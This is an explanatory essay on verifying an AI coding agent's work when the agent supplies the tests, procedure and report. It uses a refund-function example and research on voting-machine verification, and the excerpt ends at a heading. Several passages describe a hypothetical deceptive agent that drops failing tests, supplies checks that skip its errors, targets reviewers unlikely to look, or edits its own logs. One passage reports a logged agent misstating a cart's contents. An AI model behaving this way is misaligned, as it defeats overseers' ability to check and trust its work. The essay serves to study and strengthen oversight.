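# Verifying an AI System's Work When the System Supplies the Instructions for Checking It

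## The parts of a check and who supplies them

Verifying a piece of work means finding out whether it is right without simply taking the word of whoever did it. When an AI system did the work, the person checking it often depends on that same system to learn what needs checking, how to check it and how the check came out. This is common in software, where people now hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change programs with little step-by-step direction. The question is when such a check can still reveal an error or a deception.

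Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to write the function that calculates refunds. The shop's policy is to refund anything returned within 30 days of delivery, but the agent counts the 30 days from the date of purchase. It writes the function that way, writes and runs twelve tests, and reports that refunds follow the 30-day policy, that all twelve tests pass, and that the reviewer can confirm this with one command. The reviewer runs the command and sees twelve passes.

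A customer buys an £80 coat on March 1, receives it on March 8, and sends it back on April 5. That is 28 days after delivery, so the shop owes £80, but it is 35 days after purchase, so the function calculates a refund of zero. One of the twelve tests covers a return on day 35, and it passes because the agent entered zero as the correct refund.

Nobody lied here and no step failed. The agent did run the tests, and they did pass.

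### Five parts

Call the agent the checked system and the reviewer the overseer, meaning the person responsible for verifying the work. The overseer's check then has five parts, and for each one it is worth asking who supplied it. (This is a working division for comparing studies from fields that share little vocabulary. It is not an established scheme.)

| Part of the check | In the refund example | Who supplies it |
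| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that a check exists | The mention of twelve tests in the summary | The agent |
| The procedure | The command to run | The agent |
| A reference for the right result | The expected refunds in the test file | The agent |
| An observation of the actual result | Twelve passes on the screen | The reviewer's computer, running the agent's tests |
| A way to report a mismatch | A reply in the chat | The agent's own interface |

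The reviewer made an independent observation, but it didn't help because the error was in the reference. The reviewer could have found the error by using the shop's policy to work out by hand the expected refund for one customer whose refund was affected.

The last row matters once somebody notices a problem. If the reviewer can complain only by chatting with the agent, the agent may fix the function, change the test, or tell the reviewer that they have misunderstood, and nobody else at the shop hears about it.

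Parts of a check can also come from outside the conversation with the agent, through an out-of-band channel. This is a route for information that the checked system cannot alter, such as posted paper or a second device. For example, a checker could consult a printed copy of the refund policy or phone the finance department.

Parts of a check can also come from the harness, the ordinary software around an AI model that runs the model's commands and can record what happened. Kundel (2026), in *Codex, Behind the Harness*, describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles the material the model reads, gives the model tools, manages execution and carries state from one interaction to the next. A harness that runs the tests can record the result independently of what the agent later writes about it. That record is less reliable if the agent can edit the harness or the tests it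 runs.

### Three causes of a misleading check

The refund check misled the reviewer because the agent made the same mistake in the work and in the check. This can happen without bad intent. The agent settled on a meaning for "within 30 days" before it wrote anything and used that meaning throughout, so twelve more tests from the agent would have missed the mistake too.

A colleague could instead write the tests from the policy without seeing the agent's code. If the agent and the colleague each misread one rule in twenty, independently, they will both misread only one rule in 400, and the tests will pass the faulty code only if both misread that rule in the same way. When the agent writes both the code and the tests from a single reading of the policy, the tests can miss every rule it misread, or one in twenty.

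Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coding agents should be designed around the people who use them. They note that developers rarely build test suites before they prompt an AI tool, so the tests arrive with the code. When the AI produces both, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and users have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted.

In their notation, $z_H$ is the task as the user means it, $z_C$ is the task as the agent understood it, and $o$ is everything the agent produces. The user's judgment is $\text{verify}(o, z_H)$, and a system's verifiability is the expected agreement between that judgment and the true answer. A reviewer who takes the expected results from the agent's own tests is in effect computing $\text{verify}(o, z_C)$, which measures whether the output fits the agent's own understanding of the task.

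A different fault is a careless or false account, in which the agent misdescribes what happened, for instance by reporting twelve passes when it ran nine tests, or by citing a run from before its last edit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case observed while people used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. In a task about ordering pizza, one participant added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Nothing in the episode suggests an intent to mislead, and a look at the cart would have shown the error.

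A system is deliberately deceptive when it writes the account or chooses the check in order to leave the overseer with a false belief. For example, an agent that had detected an error in its refund function could drop the day-35 test, supply a command that skips it, or never mention the test suite. A reviewer who samples cases at random has some chance of finding an error caused by an honest misreading, because the system didn't place it to avoid review. A deceptive system can put the error where it predicts nobody will look and use its instructions to direct reviewers elsewhere.

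The reviewer may see the same twelve passes in each case, but the check has to be fixed differently. A shared mistake requires a reference from outside the agent, while a false account requires a fresh observation. A deceptive agent can tamper with every part of the check it supplies, so fixing one part may only leave the problem in another. For the same reason, an experiment in which people catch an agent's accidental mistakes is weak evidence that they would catch a system working against them.

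### What current agents hand to reviewers

Developers' documentation indicates how much of a check now comes from the agent. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for programmers who build on that model family, includes a suggested prompt that tells the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses earlier progress updates once the final answer appears. The prompt also tells the model to write that answer anew rather than copy its reasoning. A reviewer of such a system therefore starts from an account that the agent wrote for them after doing the work.

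Other prompts in the guide tell the model to check its work before it stops and to state any assumptions it made. The second instruction could have helped the shop, since anyone who knows the policy would question the sentence "I counted the 30 days from purchase." But it works only when the agent notices that it made a choice, and an agent that has misread a rule has no assumption to report.

Logs are a more mixed case, because the text is real output but the agent may choose which lines to cite. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), which launched its agent, OpenAI promised "verifiable evidence" in the form of citations to terminal logs (the text that commands print) and test outputs. The system message published with the launch required the agent to attach citations to its final response, each pointing to lines it chose from a file or from terminal output.

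The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the guide to a later model, makes the reviewer rely more on the agent. It tells the agent to relay the important details of command output or summarize the key lines, on the assumption that the user does not see that output. It also tells the agent to suggest next steps, such as tests, and to add verification steps for anything it could not do itself. Under these instructions, the agent can supply the notice, the procedure and the observation.

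Google's Antigravity, a platform for running coding agents, produces a longer record of the agent's work. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent writes an implementation plan and a task list before coding, shows the code changes as it makes them, and finishes with a walkthrough. For the walkthrough, it starts the application, may open a browser, and tries out functions such as adding and updating items. It then summarizes what it did to verify the result, sometimes with a screenshot or a browser recording. The user can comment on any of these, or can accept all the code changes at once without opening them. A second Google tutorial lists the contents of a walkthrough as completed features, technology stack, validation results and instructions.

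That second tutorial also contains a real example that closely resembles the refund function. The agent is given a file of code for processing orders, with discounts of 20% for VIP customers and 10% for everyone else on totals above 100. The user asks the agent to generate and run tests for the file, and the agent does so, fixing a bug along the way. The discount rules appear nowhere in the exercise except in that file. If the file had the shop's rules wrong, tests written from it would most likely have them wrong too.

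Screenshots and recordings are often stronger evidence than a summary against a false account, but they help much less against a shared mistake. The refund agent might film two returns of the same coat, one 10 days after purchase and one 40 days after. The function would pay the first and refuse the second, as the shop's policy requires. If delivery takes a week, the right and wrong rules give different results only for returns between day 31 and day 37, and an agent that does not suspect a difference has no reason to film one of those.

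Video is becoming a standard part of what agents supply for a check. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agent can record a video of a reported bug, write a fix, test it by operating the application, and record a second video showing that the bug is gone. According to IT Brief UK, product managers and designers can request features through Symphony, an OpenAI system that gives agents work from a task manager, and get back a review packet with a video walkthrough. Many people in those jobs do not read code, so the packet may be most of their check.

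Some of what a reviewer sees on screen is independent of the agent's account. OpenAI's *Review* describes a panel that shows the state of the project in Git, the standard software for tracking changes to files. The panel includes every uncommitted change, whether Codex or a person made it, so an edit that the agent left out of its summary would still appear there. If the user asks Codex for a code review, however, its comments appear in the same panel, beside the lines they concern. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes an update that similarly added a pane for the agent's plans, sources and other products, along with support for several terminals. Because independent observations and the agent's opinions can appear side by side, a reviewer can easily confuse them.

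### The case for agent-prepared evidence

Google (2025) gave a good reason for supplying this material when it announced Antigravity. Under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", it argued that scrolling through an agent's raw actions is tedious, and that plans, screenshots and recordings let a person verify the agent's logic at a glance.

The volume of work strengthens the argument, because when agents produce this much code, the realistic alternative to evidence they prepare is often no human check at all. Lopopolo's team began with three engineers and grew to seven, and in five months its agents produced about a million lines of code, or roughly 9,000 per working day, and about 1,500 merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The team found that human capacity for quality assurance had become its bottleneck, and it eventually made human review optional. IT Brief UK reports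 that some OpenAI teams using Symphony saw a 500% increase in accepted pull requests within three weeks. Wang and colleagues report that agents' patches are consistently longer than the reference solutions to the same problems.

Prepared material can also help a careful reviewer do better work. A reviewer can read the plan to learn what the agent intends before any code exists, when a misread rule is easiest to correct. A supplied command saves the reviewer from working out how to start the tests, and once the tests are running, the reviewer can add a case of their own in a minute or two.

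The agent cannot save the reviewer the effort of deciding what the right answer would be. Google's announcement describes screenshots and walkthroughs as the "necessary and sufficient context" for validating the work, but "sufficient" is too strong. In the refund example, they are enough only for a reviewer who already knows that the 30 days start at delivery. When OpenAI launched Codex, it called it essential for users to review and validate all agent-written code by hand. Less than a year later, Lopopolo's team had handed nearly all review to other agents, along with writing tests, setting up automatic checks and the evaluation harnesses. People on the team still turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and validated outcomes, so they kept some control over the reference. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over to teams without similar tooling.

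Research on electronic voting is relevant because researchers in that field have long assumed that the machine giving the instructions may be untrustworthy. Voters often learn how to check a vote from the device that recorded it, and experimenters have altered or removed those instructions to see whether voters notice. Voters have one advantage over the shop's reviewer because they know how they meant to vote.

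## What theory says about checking through an untrusted machine

Computer security has a simpler version of this problem. Any program can draw a window that looks like a login screen, so a user about to type a password needs a way to know which software will receive it. The standard remedy is a *trusted path*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a mechanism through which a user can communicate directly with the system's security functions, with enough confidence to support the system's security policy. It "can only be activated by the user or the security functions of the system", and untrusted software cannot imitate it. On Windows, for example, the operating system handles Ctrl+Alt+Delete itself, so pressing those keys before logging in brings up the real login screen.

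A coding agent's chat window is not a trusted path, because the agent writes what appears there. An approval prompt, which asks a person to permit an agent's next action, can be a trusted path if the harness draws it and shows the actual command instead of the agent's description. Records also need to be shown through a trusted path. *Method for executing trusted-path commands*, a US patent application, warns that untrusted software could misrepresent the audit records it displays to hide suspicious activity. An agent that summarizes its own command output for a reviewer could mislead the reviewer in the same way.

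### Software independence

A trusted path requires some trustworthy software. Elections are a harder case because nobody can vouch for the software. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, considered touchscreen machines that keep votes only in electronic memory. Because there is no separately made record to check the totals against, anyone who relies on them has to trust that the programmers made no serious mistake and that nobody changed the program afterwards.

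Rivest and Wack proposed a different standard, called software independence. A voting system meets it if "an undetected change or error in its software" cannot cause "an undetectable change or ...". The software may contain a fault that nobody has noticed, but if the fault changes the outcome, there must be some way to detect that change.

A system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the wrong outcome without holding the election again, and weakly software-independent if they cannot. For example, a touchscreen machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to inspect is strongly software-independent if the paper is legally the official ballot, because officials can then count it. If the paper can only expose errors, the machine is weakly software-independent.

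The shop's refund function would meet the strong standard, since the shop can recalculate any refund from its own policy and delivery records. The reviewer still approved a faulty function. Software independence concerns whether someone could detect an error, and nobody had done the calculation needed to detect this one.

*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical election in which voters fill in paper ballots, and software scans them, publishes the scans and reports the result. Auditors confirm that there are as many scans as ballots, recount the votes from the scans, and compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. This system satisfies the original definition of software independence, because that one comparison could expose an altered scan. But if the software altered 2% of the scans, the comparison would have only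 a 2% chance of finding one.

One of their stronger definitions therefore sets a minimum chance of detection, $p_0$. Let $S$ be the correct software, $S'$ any altered version of it, and $E'$ an election run on $S'$. There must be an audit $a$ such that, whatever the votes, either $E'$ gives a result that $S$ could have given, or

$$\Pr(a(E') = \text{fail}) > p_0.$$

Version 2.0 of the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, adopted in February 2021, uses the simpler form. It requires that no software or hardware fault be able to cause an undetectable change in election results.

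Rivest and Wack also warned that if people find the checks complex or difficult to use, software independence quickly turns into software dependence.

### The Benaloh challenge

Paper records help because voters can read them. Some newer systems encrypt each vote, so officials can publish all the ballots without revealing anyone's choices, and voters can confirm that theirs is among them. But a voter cannot read an encrypted ballot, so a device could receive a vote for Alice and encrypt one for Bob.

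Benaloh (2006), in *Simple Verifiable Elections*, proposed letting voters challenge the device, which researchers now call the Benaloh challenge. A year later, Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, gave the procedure in detail:

1. The voter signs in with a poll worker, receives a card that tells the device which ballot to show, and chooses Alice on the screen.
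2. The device encrypts the vote, using the election's public key and some random numbers. It prints the encrypted vote, or a short fingerprint of it, on a receipt that the voter cannot read yet.
3. The device then shows a question on the screen: should it cast this vote?
4. If the voter answers yes, the device signs the encrypted vote digitally, copies it to the card and releases the receipt. A poll worker records the vote from the card, and officials post it on a public list where the voter can look for it.
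5. If the voter answers no, the device opens the vote by printing the voter's choices and the random numbers. The voter can take the receipt away, have independent software repeat the encryption, and compare the result with what the device printed in step 2. To vote, the voter fills in a new ballot.

In step 2 the device makes what cryptographers call a commitment. The same choices, key and random numbers always produce the same encrypted vote, and an encrypted vote can be opened to only one set of choices. If the receipt holds an encrypted vote for Bob, the device cannot print random numbers that would make it open as a vote for Alice.

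The voter cannot cast an opened ballot, because the printout would prove to a vote buyer how that person voted. Voters therefore never open the ballots that are counted, so the evidence about those ballots is statistical. It relies on the device printing its commitment before it receives any sign of which ballots voters will open.

If the device shows the question first, the protection disappears. It can encrypt correctly whenever the voter answers no and substitute a vote for Bob whenever the voter answers yes. Every opened ballot would pass, and any number of the votes cast could be false.

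When the steps happen in the right order, voters need to challenge only a small share of ballots. If they open 1% at random, a device that alters 300 ballots has about a 95% chance of altering at least one that a voter opens. Benaloh concluded that at that rate, a malicious device could not expect to alter more than a few hundred ballots undetected. That many might decide a small election but would almost never matter in one with 100 million ballots. He also wrote that if nobody challenges, there is no reason to have any faith in the tally.

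The device must also be unable to tell who is likely to challenge. Benaloh's design keeps voters' identities from it, so it cannot distinguish an ordinary voter from an inspector, and a malicious device can do no better than cheat at random. *Responding to Ronald* (2007), a blog post about the scheme, suggested mixing representatives of parties and civil liberties groups among the voters to test the machines throughout election day. Benaloh noted that a dishonest poll worker could mark a voter's card to signal to the device that the voter seemed unlikely to challenge. He thought affecting a large election this way would take too many conspirators.

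### When the machine gives the instructions

The order of steps protects voters only if they notice when it changes. In *Cryptographic Voting Protocols*, Karlof, Sastry and Wagner (2005) studied two earlier schemes, by Andrew Neff and David Chaum, in which the device must likewise commit before the voter makes a choice the device cannot predict. They found that a malicious device could get around this requirement by changing the instructions.

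In one version of Neff's scheme, voters could choose a basic receipt or a detailed one, and only the detailed one let them verify that the ballot held the right candidate. The voting device was supposed to print its commitment before offering this choice. If it offered the choice first, it could change the vote of anyone who wanted a basic receipt. It could also change the other voters' votes if it collected their random challenge, a string of digits each voter picked, before printing anything. The false votes would still pass when those voters later checked their receipts against the public list.

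Chaum's scheme printed the ballot on two transparent layers, and the voter picked one to keep. A malicious device could add a question about which layer the voter planned to keep, then falsify the ballot in a way that only the other layer would reveal. The falsification would be exposed only if the voter then kept that other layer instead.

Both attacks work by showing the voter the wrong steps on the screen, without breaking the cryptography. Karlof and colleagues expected many voters to miss a small change in the steps, or to ignore it if everything else went smoothly and the numbers on the receipt matched. They analyzed designs and tested no voters, so they showed that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work. Benaloh's scheme, which they did not study, has the same weakness, because a voter who does not know that the machine should print before asking the question has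 no reason to object if it asks first.

Officials could explain the right order out of band, on a poster or in a leaflet. This only helps voters who learn about the leaflet from something other than the device, since a malicious device can leave it out. Officials could send a letter about the leaflet, but then voters need to know to expect the letter. Each independent channel needs another independent source to announce it, which creates a regress.

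In an example from Karlof and colleagues, voters cannot verify a digital signature in their heads, so a polling station gives them a second device to do it. The device needs the voting machines' public keys. If it loads them from the machines, a malicious machine can supply a false key, and the device would then approve a signature that election officials later reject.

The regress ends with something the overseer knew before the checked system had any influence, such as training, an established routine or a letter that officials always send. The shop's reviewer could phone the finance department to ask how the 30 days work. That check would be independent if the phone number came from the company directory, but if the agent supplied it, the reviewer would be relying on the agent again. The reviewer also needs to know beforehand which checks to expect, because nothing on the screen may show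 that one is missing. Even a trusted path such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete has this limit, since it does not help a user who never learned to press it.

### The chance that somebody reports a problem

Jamroga and colleagues point out that a check by voters gives the public no evidence unless people know how many voters checked, how effectively they checked, and how any errors they found would become known. Each of these can be a number. Let $v$ be the verification rate, the share of everyone affected who carries out the check. Let $d$ be the detection rate among those who check, and $r$ the share of their reports that reach somebody able to act. If the system alters $n$ items, each with a different person responsible for checking it, the chance of at least one valid report is

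$$1 - (1 - vdr)^n.$$

One altered item produces a valid report with probability $vdr$ and escapes with probability $1 - vdr$. If the cases are independent, all $n$ altered items escape with probability $(1 - vdr)^n$. Benaloh's estimate is the special case in which $v$ is 1% and challenging an altered ballot always exposes it and leads to a report.

The table uses $v = 0.055$ and $r = 0.73$, which come from different voting systems described in later sections. The results therefore illustrate the formula and do not estimate the security of any real election.

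| Detection rate among those who check ($d$) | Chance of a valid report, 1 altered item | Chance of a valid report, 100 altered items | Altered items needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 3% | 95% | 97 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 33% | 745 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

When 100 votes are altered, a check can be very likely to produce a report even if only about one voter in 18 carries it out. But this depends heavily on $d$, the number that the machine's instructions can affect most. If a device removes the verification steps from the screen, or rewrites them so that the check always passes, $d$ may fall close to zero among the voters it affects. If $d$ were zero, there would be no valid reports, however many votes were altered.

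Relying on a single AI output is like the case with one altered item, where the chance of a valid report is 3% even when $d$ is 0.76. More errors in that output would not raise that chance much, because the reviewer still makes only one decision about whether to check. If the reviewer checks 5.5% of the time, the chance of a report cannot exceed 5.5%, even if the work contains 100 errors.

Rare checking protects an election because all voters share one outcome, so one voter's discovery can protect the rest. Users of an AI system get this benefit only if they pool their reports. Suppose 100 shops each receive the same faulty refund function and send any complaints to one office. At the higher detection rate, the office has a 95% chance of hearing about the fault, and it can then warn the other shops. If each shop complains only to its own agent, most will not learn of the fault.

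Alternatively, the individual can check every time. At $d = 0.76$, they have a 76% chance of noticing the problem, and if they do, they can reject the work without anyone needing to receive a report.

### When the system can predict who will check

The formula assumes that an altered item is as likely as any other to go to someone who checks. A system that can predict who checks can defeat this assumption by targeting people who are unlikely to. Suppose that 10.5% of one half of the voters check and 0.5% of the other half do, so the overall rate is still 5.5%. If the system alters 100 votes at random, the chance of a valid report is about 95%. If it alters only votes in the second half, the chance drops to 24%.

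Ballot-marking devices, computers on which voters make their choices and which then print a paper ballot, give an attacker many ways to predict who will check the printout, and many of the easiest targets are the people the devices are meant to help. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker could target people who use large text or an audio ballot, or could try to predict who will check from the time each voter spends on the final review screen. *They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019, since updated with 2020 election data) adds voters who use a language other than English, because they may be less likely to check an English printout. Some devices also offer a setting that prints and casts a ballot without the voter looking at it, and an attacker could alter every vote cast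 that way with no chance of detection.

A coding agent that works with the same person for weeks could have even better information, such as whether that person usually runs the tests or asks about particular files.

Failures can also be linked by a common cause. Suppose a manipulation is equally likely to leave the instructions intact for everyone, with $d = 0.76$, or ruin them for everyone, with $d = 0$. Putting the average, 0.38, into the formula gives a 79% chance of at least one valid report from 100 altered votes. The true figure is 48%, because half the time nobody can detect anything. An average detection rate can therefore make a check look safer than it is, even if the average is accurate.

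Random selection makes it hard for the system to predict what will be checked, provided the system can't see or influence the selection. Jamroga and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the audit strategy but not its random choices, for instance that auditors will sample ballots but not which ones. An overseer could likewise tell a coding agent that a person will recalculate 5% of its results by hand, as long as the overseer draws the sample after the agent has finished and can no longer change the results.

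### How many complaints are enough

A single valid report may not change anything. In the first row of the table, 100 altered votes lead to about three valid reports on average. In a large election, officials might easily dismiss three complaints as voters' own mistakes.

Bernhard and colleagues modeled how many complaints an attack would generate. Let $N$ be the number of voters, $m$ the winner's margin as a share of the votes, and $c$ the share of all altered ballots that voters notice and correct. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two, and corrected ballots gain the attacker nothing. To erase the margin, the attacker therefore has to alter about

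$$\frac{mN}{2(1-c)}$$

ballots, and voters will complain about a share $c$ of them.

Suppose the margin is 1% and each polling place has 1,000 voters. If voters correct 20% of altered ballots, the attacker has to alter an average of 6.25 ballots per polling place, which leads to 1.25 complaints, probably too few to raise an alarm. If voters correct 80%, the attacker has to alter 25 ballots, which leads to 20 complaints. Better checking increases complaints in two ways, because voters report a larger share of the alterations and the attacker has to make more of them.

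Officials then have to decide how many complaints justify a response. If they act once a share $a^*$ of all voters has complained, an attack that just changes the outcome will trigger a response when

$$c > \frac{2a^*}{m + 2a^*}.$$

Rerunning an election is expensive, so officials might require complaints from 1% of voters before ordering a rerun. With a margin of 0.5%, voters would have to correct more than 80% of altered ballots to reach that threshold. An investigation costs less and might begin after complaints from 0.1% of voters, in which case they would have to correct about 29% of altered ballots.

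Security improves greatly when few voters use ballot-marking devices. In Maryland, where most voters mark paper by hand, 1.8% used the devices. An attacker would have to alter a much larger share of so few ballots, so a correction rate of 6.7% would be enough to produce complaints from 1% of device users. Bernhard and colleagues caution that their model overestimates security because it leaves out attackers who choose their targets.

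### Testing the machine instead

If voters cannot provide enough protection, officials could test the devices by entering practice votes before or during the election and checking the printouts. Stark and Xie calculated that if malware randomly altered one voting session in 100, testers would need about 300 practice votes, or roughly 25 hours of work, to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A device can serve only about 140 voters a day, so testers could not finish testing even one device on election day, even if nobody voted on it.

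A competent attacker would target particular sessions rather than random ones. The malware could activate only for a certain combination of language, text size, speed and number of changed selections, so testers would have to imitate the full range of real voters. Stark and Xie calculated that, to have a 95% chance of catching changes to 5% of sessions, testers might first have to observe more than a million voters in detail. In 2020, 99.7% of US election jurisdictions had fewer voters than that, and watching people vote that closely would be illegal. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows exactly how voters behave and exploits every gap in the testers' knowledge, so a cruder attack would be easier to find.

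Officials could also count how many voters ask to start over after seeing their printouts, and investigate if the number is unusually high. Stark and Xie estimated how many voters a contest with a 1% margin would need for this to work with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing an attack. They assumed that 0.5% of voters start over even when the devices work properly. If 7% of voters with altered ballots noticed and started over, the contest would need about 451,000 voters. If 25% did, it would need about 37,000. Median turnout per jurisdiction in 2020 was 4,470.

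Rivest and Wack observed that a test that finds a fault in voting software doesn't show whether the fault affected the election's outcome. Tests can also miss ordinary faults. Rivest and Wack cite a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. A normal round of practice votes probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it wouldn't have filled the memory.

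These limits apply only partly to AI systems. A coding agent accepts free text, so it has far more possible inputs than a ballot-marking device, and random testing is even less likely to hit the one that triggers a fault. But a company can often record its staff's real requests and test the agent on them, while ballot secrecy forbids doing the same with voters.

### Complaints that are false or impossible to prove

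Suppose a voter does notice that the printout names Bob and tells a poll worker. The poll worker has no way to find out what the voter pressed. The voter may have made a mistake, or may be lying to cast doubt on the election.

The difficulty arises because ballot secrecy conflicts with verifiability. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, points out that if voters put their names on their ballots, anyone could verify that the right people had voted, but the ballots would no longer be secret. Stark and Xie note that only the voter can get evidence of a misprinted ballot, and that the devices give voters no way to prove to anyone else what they saw.

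A malicious machine can take advantage of this. In the schemes that Karlof and colleagues studied, the device signs each receipt, mainly so that voters cannot forge one and falsely claim fraud. A voter with a real complaint therefore needs a receipt with a valid signature. A device that is about to be caught could print an invalid signature, so that the receipt looked like the voter's own forgery. It could print another machine's identification number to direct suspicion there. Or it could ignore the input of only one voter in 50, so that it would probably work correctly when that voter tried to show a poll worker the fault.

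False complaints are also a threat. Anyone who wants to discredit an election can encourage voters to start over for no reason, which is legal, as Stark and Xie point out. Jamroga and colleagues found that the original definition of software independence does not exclude false alarms. Read literally, it would accept a system that rejects every result. They therefore require that an audit never reject a correct election, but voter complaints cannot meet that standard. If officials respond to a handful of complaints, a few people can disrupt an honest election, but if they wait for hundreds, a real attack may succeed.

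Confirming a fault may not make it possible to correct the result either. When a ballot-marking device has misprinted votes, the paper record is wrong too, and a recount will reproduce the error. Stark and Xie conclude that the only remedy is a new election, so a system with ballot-marking devices is not strongly software-independent.

People who check an AI system's work are usually in a better position. The shop's reviewer can show anyone the refund policy, the delivery date and the refund of zero, and the shop can then pay the customer the £80. What the agent reported is harder to prove afterwards if the agent can edit the only record, and repeating the request may produce a different answer. The reviewer would need a log from the harness, stored where the agent cannot change it.

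## Voting experiments with false or missing instructions

Karlof, Sastry and Wagner showed that a voting machine could cheat by changing the steps on its screen, but they did not test how many voters would notice. Other researchers have since tested this, mostly with people voting over the internet. They invite volunteers to try a voting website, tell them the study is about how easy the site is to use, and then make the site cheat. These experiments are the closest to the case of an AI system that explains how to check its own work, because the researchers alter the instructions as well as the result.

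### How people check a vote cast online

Most of these experiments concern cast-as-intended verification, in which voters check that the voting device submitted the choice they made. The device is usually the voter's own computer or phone, which an attacker may control.

Swiss elections have used return codes since 2015. A return code appears on the screen after voting, and the voter compares it with a personal sheet received by post. Kulyk, Henzel and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing “Challenge-Based” and “Code-Based” Internet Voting Verification Implementations*, describe the Swiss procedure. For a voter who wants Alice, it goes like this:

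1. The voter receives a sheet that lists a code beside each candidate, such as 6670 for Alice and 8515 for Bob. Every voter has different codes.
2. The voter logs in and chooses Alice. The device encrypts the choice and sends it to the voting system.
3. The voting system finds this voter's code for the vote that arrived and sends it back, and the device displays it.
4. The voter checks that the displayed code is the one beside Alice.
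5. If it is, the voter types in a confirmation code from the sheet. The system does not count the vote without it.
6. The system sends back a finalisation code, which the voter also compares with the sheet.

A device that submits a vote for Bob gets 8515 back. It can display 6670 only by a lucky guess, because it has never had access to the sheet. In *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*, Hilt, Mack and colleagues (2026) explain that several independent servers generate each code together, and only if they all agree on the vote. The code is therefore reliable as long as at least one server is honest and nobody has interfered with the printing or the post.

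The sheet gives the voter a reference that the device cannot alter. But the device still controls what the screen shows, so an attacker's best option is to convince the voter that there is no code to compare.

Tracking codes need no secret sheet. Nissen, Kulyk and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Evaluation of Verifiable Voting Systems Based on Tracking Code Verification*, built a system that works as follows:

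1. The system gives the voter a code, or lets the voter choose half of it.
2. The voter votes, and the system stores the code with the vote.
3. After the count, officials publish every vote in readable form beside its code.
4. The voter finds their own code in the list and checks the vote next to it.

An attacker who controls the voting system could give the same code to two people who both voted for Alice. Both would find the same vote for Alice beside that code, so the attacker could replace the other vote with one for Bob. Nissen and colleagues assign the codes before anyone votes, so that the attacker can't be sure who will vote the same way. Voters still can't discover an altered vote until the election is over.

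In Estonia, people who vote on a computer can check their vote with a phone. The phone scans a QR code on the computer's screen and displays the vote that the system stored.

### Changing the vote or removing the check

An attacker who controls the voting device can use vote tampering or verification prevention. Vote tampering changes the vote but leaves the verification steps in place, so a voter who follows them will see a wrong code or a wrong name. Verification prevention changes the vote and also removes or rewrites the steps on the screen, often adding a message that all is well.

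Suppose the refund agent wrote its faulty function but still told the reviewer to recalculate one affected refund from the shop's policy. That would resemble vote tampering, since the reviewer could find the error by following the instructions. If the agent instead said it had already done the recalculation, that would resemble verification prevention.

In *Towards Improving the Efficacy of Code-Based Verification in Internet Voting*, Kulyk, Volkamer and colleagues (2020) tested both manipulations in a laboratory with 128 people. Each participant played a voter who wanted to vote for the SPD, a German party. Some received an instruction sheet modelled on the one Swiss voters got. Its three linked boxes left out the comparison in step 4, and it did not explain what to do if no code appeared. Others received an improved sheet with eight numbered steps. It told them to contact support immediately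 if the code was wrong or missing, and gave a phone number. The researchers also reworded the website that went with the improved sheet.

In the test of vote tampering, the website displayed a wrong code, left out the advice about codes that did not match, and said the code could be anywhere on the sheet. A voter who found the code beside another party might therefore have been satisfied. In the test of verification prevention, the website replaced the code and the instructions for checking it with a message congratulating the voter on casting a vote.

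| Manipulation | Noticed, original sheet | Noticed, improved sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong code displayed | 16 of 21 (76%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| Code removed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

These detection rates count everyone exposed to the manipulation. (The percentages are recalculated from the counts, because the paper prints 9.1% for 2 of 20. Its group sizes also add up to slightly more than 128, so the counts may be off by a few people.)

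The earlier table on the chance of a valid report uses the original sheet's rates, 76% and 10%, as its two nonzero values of $d$. Its first two rows therefore compare displaying a wrong code with removing the code.

The improved sheet helped against both manipulations, and neither improvement is likely to be due to chance ($p$ is about 0.02 for each). This is good evidence for putting instructions on paper, where the device can't change them. Still, 12 of the 21 people with the improved sheet accepted a screen without a code, although its instructions were to contact support if that happened.

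Hilt, Berens and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic User Evaluation of a Second Device based cast-as-intended Verifiability Approach*, found an even larger gap with an Estonian-style check. First, 133 people used an honest system. Two weeks later, those who returned voted again on what they believed was an improved version, and 79 provided usable results. When the system changed their vote, 40 of 42 people noticed, compared with 9 of 37 when it left out the QR code.

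Hilt and colleagues invited back only people who had checked their vote in the first phase, so both rates are probably higher than for voters in general. Even so, 28 of the 37 people whose QR code was missing did not report it, although all 37 had scanned the code two weeks earlier.

People can also fail to notice when an expected message on another channel doesn't arrive. Kulyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Gjøsteen and Lund on a Norwegian voting system that sent return codes by text message. The experimenters sent no code and left the website unchanged, and 6 of 30 participants noticed the missing code. Kulyk and colleagues suggest that their own result of 2 in 20 was lower because the website in their experiment reassured voters. That is plausible, but the groups are too small to establish it.

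Vote tampering leaves the voter with two differing things to compare, but a voter whose device has removed the check has to remember that something else should be on the screen. This problem comes from relying on the system being checked to tell voters about the check, and even a perfect paper reference doesn't solve it unless the voter consults it.

### Checks that people are told to make

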